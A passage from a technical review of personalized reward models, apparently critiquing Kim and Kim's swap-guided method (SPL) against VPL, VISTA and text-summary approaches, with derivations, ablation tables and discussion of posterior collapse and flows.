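For the swapped user, c_d becomes (−0.6, 0.1) and c_s stays the same. If the starting sample is also mirrored, at (−0.5, 1.0), the same formulas give (−1.27, 1.01), an exact mirror image of the real user's result. An ordinary IAF could put the first element of the full c into the shift instead, so that m₁ is 0.9 for the real user and −0.3 for the swapped one. With the scales unchanged, the first element of the result would be 1.57 for the real user and −0.97 for the swapped one. These values don't mirror each other because the shift now includes part of c_s.

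However, splitting c alone doesn't guarantee the mirror pattern. The example also relies on a shift that changes sign when all its inputs do, and a scale that stays the same when z changes sign. Ordinary networks don't have these properties. Adding a constant of 0.2 to m₁, as a bias in the network might, changes the first elements to 1.47 and −1.07.

In SPL's flow, c_s can affect z only through the scale, and its influence may be small. Kingma and colleagues compared the full IAF with a version that fixes every scale at 1 and found almost no difference in performance on natural images. That result may not hold for preference data.

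### Scaling and shifting the text embedding

VPL joins z to the text embedding and passes the result to the reward network. SPL uses z to modify the embedding itself, a technique that Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed for answering questions about images. A small network turns z into a scale g(z) and a shift b(z), with one value of each for every feature of the embedding e. The decoder then scores

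e′ = g(z) ⊙ e + b(z).

Perez and colleagues point out that joining a second input to the first, as VPL does, only gives each unit of the next layer a bias that depends on that input. Their method can also amplify a feature, switch it off or reverse its sign. In a reward model, the difference is clearest when the last layer is linear with weights w. The score difference between the chosen and rejected responses is then

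Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(z)(eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻).

The shift b(z) cancels, just as z does when VPL's decoder is a single linear layer. The scale remains, so z can change the ranking without a hidden layer.

Suppose one feature of the embedding is +1 for a dog sentence and −1 for a cat sentence, with a weight of 1. If one user's scale for this feature is 1.1, the dog sentence's reward is 2.2 higher, which gives it a 90% probability of being preferred. If another user's scale is −1.1, the cat sentence gets that probability instead. The scales of the features that distinguish birds from rabbits can stay the same for both users, so their shared preferences are unaffected.

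Perez and colleagues tested the technique on computer-generated images of simple objects, with questions that take several steps to answer. Their model answered 2.3% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 4.5% for the best earlier model trained without extra supervision. That earlier model joined the question's features to the image's, but the two models also differed in other ways.

Modulation makes it easier for the decoder to use z but doesn't force it to. If the small network learns to output the same scale for every z, the decoder becomes a single-reward model again. The minimal model of VPL analysed earlier also multiplies z by a weight to get the score difference, and it still has a saddle point where training can stall.

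Kim and Kim call this part adaptive latent conditioning. They write that the decoder relies more on z when the information about a user is clear, and behaves more like the base model when that information is uncertain. The formula provides no direct way to do this, because the decoder receives a sample of z, not the spread of the posterior. The decoder might infer the uncertainty if uncertain users had codes in a particular region, such as near zero. Otherwise, it can only learn to discount z by an amount that suits users on average.

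### The full loss and the training loop

For one user and one target comparison, SPL minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, z_K) − r(x, y⁻, z_K)) + β · [log q(z_K | C) − log p(z_K)] + λ · L_swap.

VPL's exact formula for the KL term doesn't apply after a flow, so the program estimates it from the sample. With a standard normal prior, the constants cancel and the estimate is

Σᵢ [½ z_K,ᵢ² − ½ εᵢ² − ½ ℓᵢ − Σₖ log tₖ,ᵢ].

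If the flow in the worked example ended after one step, this would come to 1.36 nats. A single estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is, so the program should not cut off negative values.

One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a user, a set of context comparisons and a target comparison. Compute the embeddings of all the responses.
2. Run the encoder on the context comparisons to get μ, ℓ and c.
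3. Exchange the chosen and rejected responses in every context comparison and run the same encoder again to get μ_swap, ℓ_swap and c_swap.
4. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and compute z₀ = μ + exp(ℓ/2) ⊙ ε.
5. Compute c_d and c_s.
6. Apply the flow steps to z₀, adding up the logarithms of the scales, to get z_K.
7. Use z_K to scale and shift the embeddings of the two target responses, and score both.
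8. Compute the three losses and update the encoder, flow and decoder together.

Kim and Kim use two flow steps, a 1,024-dimensional z and a learning rate of 0.0001. Their printed algorithm draws z₀ from N(μ, ℓ), but ℓ is the log-variance, so a literal implementation would give z₀ the wrong variance.

The target comparison must not be among the context comparisons. This matters even more here than in VPL, because c_d isolates the part of the encoder's output that depends on the recorded choices and feeds directly into the shift. If those choices include the target's label, the flow can pass it to the decoder.

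Encoding a new user also requires both encoder passes, because the flow can't run without c_swap. The second pass takes little compute compared with the embeddings. On UF-P-4, SPL took less than 2% longer to train than VPL and used about 0.4 GB more memory.

Kim and Kim propose training a policy with z_K drawn from the posteriors of users in the data, which avoids samples from the prior that don't resemble any user.

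### What the proof covers

Kim and Kim's proof concerns how closely the model's predictions for a user and the swapped user mirror each other. Write Δ(z) for the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The swap error is

δ = σ(Δ(z_K)) − σ(−Δ(z_K,swap)).

The error is zero when the model assigns the same probability to the user's choice and to the swapped user's opposite choice. The proof bounds it in two stages.

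The first stage shows that

|δ| ≤ ¼ |Δ(z_K) + Δ(−z_K)| + ¼ L · ‖z_K + z_K,swap‖,

where L limits how fast Δ can change with z. The first term measures how far the decoder is from reversing its preference when z changes sign. The second measures how far the two codes are from being mirror images.

The second stage tracks the mismatch between the codes through the flow. At each step, the bound multiplies the existing mismatch by a factor and adds the amounts by which the shift and scale networks depart from the mirror pattern. The bound for an ordinary IAF has two more terms, one for the influence of c_s on the shift and one for the influence of c_d on the scale. The preferential flow blocks both influences, so its bound lacks these terms and is no larger than that of an ordinary IAF, provided that both flows have the same limits on their networks, initial mismatch and limit on the decoder's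 asymmetry.

A lower upper bound does not imply a smaller error. An ordinary IAF could learn to ignore c_s in its shift and c_d in its scale, and do just as well. The bounds may also be too loose to be informative. A sample from a standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions has a length of about 32. If the scale is at most 1 and both networks change by at most 0.1 per unit of z, the mismatch could grow by a factor of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 32 = 4.3 in each step, or about 18 in two steps. With L = 1, an initial mismatch of 1 would then contribute 4.6 to the bound on an error that can never exceed 1.

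Kim and Kim argue that the swap loss directly reduces the initial mismatch. That isn't guaranteed, because the mismatch depends on the lengths of μ and μ_swap, whereas the swap loss depends only on their directions. The training loss also doesn't include the swap error or any term that makes the decoder reverse its preferences with z.

The proof is about symmetry and does not rule out collapse. An encoder that assigns the same mean v to every real user and −v to every swapped user has no mismatch in its means. A decoder that ignores z and scores every pair equally has zero swap error. In their conference slides, Kim and Kim say that using the structure of swapped pairs "prevents posterior collapse", which is more than the proof supports.

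Perfect symmetry might even favour giving all users the same code. If reversing z always reversed the decoder's preference, the decoder would have no preference between any two responses at z = 0, even between birds and rabbits. Every user would then need a nonzero code just to express the preferences that everyone shares, and v could serve as that code for all of them. A test that replaces z with noise from the prior would miss this collapse.

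Wang and colleagues build autoencoders from one-to-one functions, so that different values of z always give different distributions of the data, whatever the network's weights. They prove that this guarantees the model's exact posterior can't equal the prior. SPL's decoder isn't restricted to one-to-one functions, since its scale g(z) can be constant.

### When a richer posterior can help

When the decoder ignores z, the exact posterior equals the prior. The prior is a Gaussian, which VPL's encoder can already produce, so a flow can't improve the approximation. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that an approximation can't "uncollapse" a collapsed posterior.

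They also note an exception when the decoder does use z but the encoder can only produce very simple distributions. The approximate posterior may then collapse although the exact one has not. A flow could help here, but preference data may not often require one. Kim and Kim argue that a posterior with several peaks can capture more complex preferences than a Gaussian. However, a population with four types of user needs four groups of posteriors, not four peaks in each user's posterior. Four separate Gaussians are enough if the contexts identify the types.

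A posterior with several peaks is useful when a single user's type is uncertain. In the two-type example with r = 0.9, one contested answer leaves a 90:10 split, which a Gaussian represents poorly. After two contested answers that point to the same type, that type has a probability of about 99%, and one peak is nearly sufficient. At a β of a few millionths, the objective also does little to make the encoder represent the remaining uncertainty. If the flow improves SPL, the improvement may therefore not come from its ability to represent several peaks.

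### A second route for user information

Information about the user also reaches z through the extra output c. Without c, every user's sample would pass through the same flow, and because the flow is invertible, z_K would contain exactly as much information about the user as z₀. Kingma and colleagues note that a Gaussian posterior followed by a flow is equivalent to a Gaussian posterior with a more flexible prior. SPL without c would therefore amount to VPL with a learned prior and an extra layer in the decoder.

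Because the shift depends on c, it can differ between users even when z₀ doesn't. Suppose μ = 0 and s = 1 for everyone, so the Gaussian has fully collapsed. If c_d is positive for dog lovers and negative for cat lovers, the shift can still move their codes apart. The encoder outputs c without adding noise, and the swap loss doesn't act on c. The KL term does penalise this separation, because it applies to z_K, but the penalty is negligible at Kim and Kim's β.

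VPL's encoder could in principle put the same information into μ. But the subtraction that gives c_d removes everything that depends only on which texts appeared, and it does so from the first training step. Suppose one element of c is 5.6, of which 5 comes from the texts in the context and 0.6 from the user's choices. After the swap it is 4.4, so c_d is 0.6 and c_s is 5. The swap loss encourages the same separation in μ, but gradually and with a tiny weight.

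If this explains much of SPL's success, a simpler model without the flow should do nearly as well. It would compute the posterior mean directly from c_d and keep an ordinary Gaussian posterior. Kim and Kim's comparisons don't include such a model. The collapsed point would still remain, because no gradient reaches c while the decoder ignores z.

The second route also makes active units harder to interpret, because Kim and Kim don't say whether they measure the posterior mean before or after the flow. This makes no difference for VPL. For SPL, a count taken before the flow would miss user information that arrives through c, while a count taken after it would include that information but could also include variation in the texts that arrives through c_s. Either way, the counts for VPL and SPL don't measure quite the same thing.

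A developer should report both. The mean after the flow generally has no formula, so the program has to average samples of z_K for each user. If the samples have a variance of 1, an average of 100 independent ones has a variance of 0.01 from noise alone. That is twice Kim and Kim's threshold of 0.005, so every dimension would count as active even if all users had the same posterior. Using the same draws of ε for every user avoids this error.

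## Which parts of the swap-guided method matter, and how it does on survey data

SPL makes three changes to VPL, so a developer can't tell from its higher accuracy on UF-P-4 which of them to adopt. Kim and Kim also trained versions without some of these changes. The table combines their UF-P-4 results for both Llama models, with accuracy and active units in per cent. "Modulation" means that z scales and shifts the text embedding. A dash marks a value they don't report.

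| Flow | Swap loss | Modulation | 3B accuracy | 3B active units | 8B accuracy | 8B active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VPL) | no | no | 57.03 | 0 | 57.14 | 0 |
| None | yes | no | 57.56 | 46 | 57.18 | 0 |
| None | no | yes | – | – | 56.95 | 0 |
| None | yes | yes | – | – | 56.87 | 0 |
| Plain | no | no | 58.01 | 39 | 58.65 | – |
| Plain | yes | yes | 59.50 | – | 60.56 | – |
| Preferential | no | no | – | – | 59.10 | 11 |
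| Preferential | yes | no | – | – | 62.14 | 94 |
| Preferential | no | yes | 58.53 | 79 | 62.08 | 93 |
| Preferential (SPL) | yes | yes | 61.56 | 82 | 62.21 | 96 |

The single-reward models scored 57.07% and 57.40%. As before, a gap of less than about 1.3 points between two models on these data could be chance. Kim and Kim don't report the spread across seeds for the 8B runs that leave out components, so these may be single runs. Where they repeated a run on UF-P-4, the standard deviation was below half a point, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain a gap of three points.

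### The flow and the swap loss

On the 8B model, no version without a flow has active units or beats the single-reward model. The preferential flow alone reaches 59.10%. Adding either the swap loss or modulation raises this to about 62.1%, and adding both gives only 0.1 points more, so the two seem interchangeable on this model.

The 3B results don't follow this pattern. With the preferential flow and modulation, the swap loss adds 3.0 points on the 3B model and 0.1 on the 8B model. Without a flow or modulation, it activates 46% of the dimensions on the 3B model and none on the 8B model, and accuracy rises by at most half a point. Kim and Kim attribute the small gain to the single peak of VPL's Gaussian posterior. But a single peak is enough when the context identifies the user's type, so the active dimensions may just contain variation that doesn't help the decoder.

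In the full method, the preferential flow scores 2.1 points higher than a plain one on the 3B model and 1.7 higher on the 8B model. On UF-P-2, its advantage is only 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively, which could be chance.

On the 8B model, the preferential flow beats a plain flow by only 0.45 points when both lack the other two components. This suggests that isolating the effect of the user's choices in c_d is not enough to make SPL work well. The gain may be small because c_d gives z a cleaner signal but doesn't make the decoder use it.

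Kim and Kim also varied the number of flow steps. One step gave 60.58%, two gave 62.21% and four gave 61.92%. They attribute the drop at four steps to unnecessary flexibility, but a 0.3-point difference is too small to need an explanation. A single step provides about two thirds of the gain over the single-reward model.

### How strong the swap loss has to be

On the 3B model, Kim and Kim varied the weight λ of the swap loss a thousandfold.

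| λ | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.53 | 79% |
| 0.000001 | 59.74 | 72% |
| 0.00001 | 61.56 | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 60.90 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 61.19 | 81% |

Even at a weight of 0.000001, accuracy is 1.2 points higher than without the swap loss. Above 0.00001, increasing the weight a hundredfold makes little difference. This pattern is hard to explain as a trade-off between the swap loss and the prediction loss. It fits the earlier suggestion that AdamW amplifies small, steady gradients. Repeating the sweep with plain gradient descent would test that suggestion.

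The share of active units is a poor guide to the right weight, because it falls from 79% to 72% between the first two rows while accuracy rises. The weight η on the variance part of the loss hardly matters. Values from 0.1 to 1 all gave accuracies between 61.2% and 61.6%. Kim and Kim list a training set and an evaluation set but no separate validation set. If they chose the number of flow steps, λ and η on the evaluation samples, SPL's published accuracy is slightly too high.

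### Flipped labels

In another test on the 3B model, Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels in UF-P-4. The full method scored 61.41%, almost the same as with clean labels. Without modulation it scored 58.08%, although 80% of its dimensions stayed active. With both modulation and the swap loss removed, it collapsed and scored 56.92%, level with VPL.

They conclude that modulation is essential for robustness to noise, but they don't report the 3B run without modulation on clean labels that would be needed to support this. Leaving out modulation lowered the 8B model's score by only 0.07 points, but the 3B model depended on the swap loss far more than the 8B model did, so it might lose three points without modulation even when no labels are wrong.

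The test probably measures only the effect of errors in the training data. If the evaluation targets had been flipped too, a model that is right 61.56% of the time would have scored about 56%. The evaluation contexts were probably clean as well. Flipping an error-free answer a quarter of the time removes about four fifths of its information about which of two types the user belongs to. SPL lost 3.4 points just from having fewer context comparisons, so contexts this noisy should have lowered its accuracy by more than 0.15 points. The test therefore probably doesn't show how well SPL works for a new user who answers carelessly.

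### Choosing components

Leaving out parts of SPL would save little computing time. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, SPL needed 13.6 GPU hours with the 3B model and 23.9 with the 8B model, compared with 13.4 and 23.8 for VPL.

For a developer who already has a VPL model, the best-supported addition is the preferential flow with two steps, together with the swap loss at a weight of 0.00001 or more. The swap loss alone does not fix the collapse on either model. Modulation is worth including mainly because it adds little overhead. Kim and Kim's training curves for the 8B model show higher accuracy early on with modulation, but almost the same final accuracy. This advice rests on one data set with four simulated types of user.

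### A related model on survey answers

*VISTA* applies the swap loss to real people's survey answers. Its value model is a variant of VPL with a 32-dimensional z and SPL-style modulation, but no flow. The encoder takes the statements a person chose, and the decoder predicts the person's other answers.

The model was tested on three data sets:

- Food2D contains simulated users who choose between meal suggestions according to their taste for spicy and vegetarian food. Their choices are so noisy that even a model that knew their tastes exactly would be right only about 66% of the time.
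- The World Values Survey data cover 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, with questions on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration.
- PrimeX has 858 Americans. In the version below, the model sees 18 answers about a person's general view of the world and predicts opinions on medicine, science and risk.

*VISTA* compares its model with two that represent each user as a point instead of a distribution. PAL places the user among a set of learned prototypes, and LoRe gives each user a weighted sum of shared reward functions. The table shows percentage accuracy with the user's own representation, a population control that has no personal information, and another user's representation.

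| Data | Model | Own | Population | Another person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D | VISTA | 62.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Food2D | PAL | 60.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Food2D | LoRe | 59.1 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| World Values Survey | VISTA | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| World Values Survey | PAL | 78.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| World Values Survey | LoRe | 75.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| PrimeX | VISTA | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| PrimeX | PAL | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
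| PrimeX | LoRe | 62.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

VISTA clearly uses its user variable. Replacing it with another person's lowers its score by 11.4 points on Food2D, 8.7 on the World Values Survey, and 16 on the survey's contested questions. Kim and Kim's accuracies and active units cannot provide this kind of evidence, most of which comes from real people.

The advantage over point estimates is smaller than these figures suggest. PAL loses 9.3 and 6.6 points in the same test, so VISTA's losses are only 2.1 points larger on both data sets. On the World Values Survey, only 0.9 points of that gap come from VISTA's better predictions with the right z. The rest comes from its worse predictions with the wrong z. On Food2D the confidence intervals of the two losses overlap, and on PrimeX the models are level. VISTA also predicts from the posterior mean, which is itself a point estimate, and needs the full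 distribution only to choose questions.

### How much credit the swap loss deserves

*VISTA* reports no run without the swap loss, so its results can't show whether the loss prevented collapse. The training objective includes the loss, and the search over settings added free bits and a gradual rise in β, but six of the search's 15 runs still appear to have collapsed.

The final KL weight, β, ranged from 0.03 to 0.28, at least 10,000 times Kim and Kim's middle value, so the KL penalty could plausibly matter here. However, successful and failed runs used similar weights. With 16 dimensions, for example, one run succeeded at β = 0.0317 and another failed at 0.0314, but the failed run also had a learning rate almost three times as high and a larger free-bits allowance. The paper chose 32 dimensions because all three runs of that size succeeded. If every run had the same 60% chance of success,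 all three would succeed 22% of the time, so the evidence for this size is weak.

Another part of the method might explain the good results. After the encoder has estimated a person's z, VISTA refines the estimate with 100 gradient steps. Each step changes z to fit the person's observed answers better, with a penalty for moving far from the encoder's estimate. This is called semi-amortised inference, because everyone shares the same encoder but the refinement is run separately for each person. Training alternates between refining everyone's z and updating the decoder to predict from the refined values.

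Refinement can make z informative even if the encoder gives every user the same starting point, as long as the decoder's output depends on z. The accuracies above therefore don't show how well the encoder works by itself.

VISTA's question selection is some evidence that the encoder responds to users. After each answer, one pass through the encoder updates the posterior, and the system picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the remaining answers. On the World Values Survey, the first question provided 43.5% of the gain that a person's full set of answers would give, and the first two provided 70.1%. The system stopped after about eight of 131 questions, with 94% of the gain. These results would be surprising if the encoder had collapsed, because a constant encoder would have no basis for choosing questions.

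Surveys also suit a user variable better than UF-P does. Thousands of people answer the same 226 questions, so the encoder can learn what each answer reveals. Each person supplies about 130 context answers, compared with at most eight in Kim and Kim's runs. Contested questions account for 46% of the scored answers. VISTA's success doesn't show that the same method would work on a few comparisons between arbitrary texts.

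Even an informative z only partly helps predict minority answers. In another experiment, a second network turned z into a vector that steered a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On survey questions where a person disagreed with the majority, steering with that person's z raised accuracy to 40.7%, 6.4 points higher than with a population-average z. On PrimeX, accuracy on such questions rose by 11.2 points to 24.4%, while accuracy on majority answers fell by 3.7 points.

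### Summaries in words instead of a vector

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces z with a short text summary, which a language model writes from the user's past comparisons. The summary is limited to fewer than 50 or 100 words, depending on the data. The reward model takes it as input along with each response. Training alternates between the two models, and the summariser gets a higher reward when its text helps the reward model predict the user's choices.

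Two of the paper's authors also worked on VPL, and the comparison uses the original VPL code. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Qwen2.5 reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. The training data included other conversations from "known" PRISM users but none from "new" users.

| User information | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PRISM, known | PRISM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single reward) | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
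| VPL | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summary | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Trained summary | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Stated preferences | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

On UF-P-2, VPL again gains almost nothing, while trained summaries do as well as giving the reward model the user's true type. The summariser is given only two to four past comparisons, so even that few are enough to identify the type. This is the clearest evidence that VPL's failure on such data isn't caused by a lack of information about users.

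Nam and colleagues suspect that a fixed-length vector loses too much of the text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a single number is enough to distinguish two types. Their runs suggest two other explanations, though both are inferences. VPL may have had too little training. One pass through 10,000 samples at their listed batch size of 256 is only 39 updates, which may be too few to escape collapse. Also, a reward model built on a language model can partly interpret a phrase such as "prefers cats" before reward training begins, whereas z has no meaning until the encoder and decoder have been trained together.

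Text summaries of users still require joint training, though. Accuracy on UF-P-2 approached 70% only when the summariser and the reward model were trained together. With a fixed summariser, the same small reward model reached 59.9%. With a trained summariser and a fixed reward model, accuracy was 53.5%. Even summaries by GPT-4o gave only 59.3% with a larger reward model.

A test on Pets shows that z can be informative about the kinds of users seen in training but not about others. Nam and colleagues trained models on dog lovers and cat lovers, and VPL predicted their choices perfectly. They then tested the models on users who preferred birds or rabbits, with context comparisons about those animals. VPL scored 44.8%, no better than guessing, while trained summaries scored 93.7%. VPL had learned to tell the two known groups apart, but not to infer an unfamiliar preference from a person's choices.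 Testing only on new dog lovers and cat lovers would not reveal this.

### Comparisons on real conversations

The advantage of summaries largely disappears on PRISM. With about 1,000 test samples, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so most gaps in the two PRISM columns could be due to chance. For new users, the single-reward model scores higher than VPL, trained summaries and even the model that reads people's stated preferences. Nam and colleagues attribute this to having too little data for such varied users.

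Two other comparisons also use PRISM and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* keeps only users with at least five comparisons, and only pairs on which five language model judges disagree. Neither method was consistently better: on Chatbot Arena, VPL scored 55% to 57% and PAL scored 57% to 61%, while on PRISM, VPL scored 58% and PAL scored 54% to 57%.

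*P-GenRM* (2026) adds an ordinary fine-tuned reward model to such a comparison. In the paper's two settings, the ordinary model beat VPL by 9 and 12 points on Chatbot Arena and by 5 and 4 points on PRISM. It beat PAL by similar or larger margins. PAL has no posterior, so posterior collapse can't explain its result. VPL's score is also too low for collapse alone to explain, as in the VRF experiments. Both methods may have overfitted the few comparisons they had per user, or learned less from the text than the ordinary model did.

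*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found a much larger gap between the two methods. VPL scored 78% with five answers per user and 80% with ten or twenty, while PAL rose from 56% to 61%. VPL's scores barely changed, perhaps because five answers already identify the user, or because the model makes little use of the answers. Giving each user another person's z would show which explanation is right.
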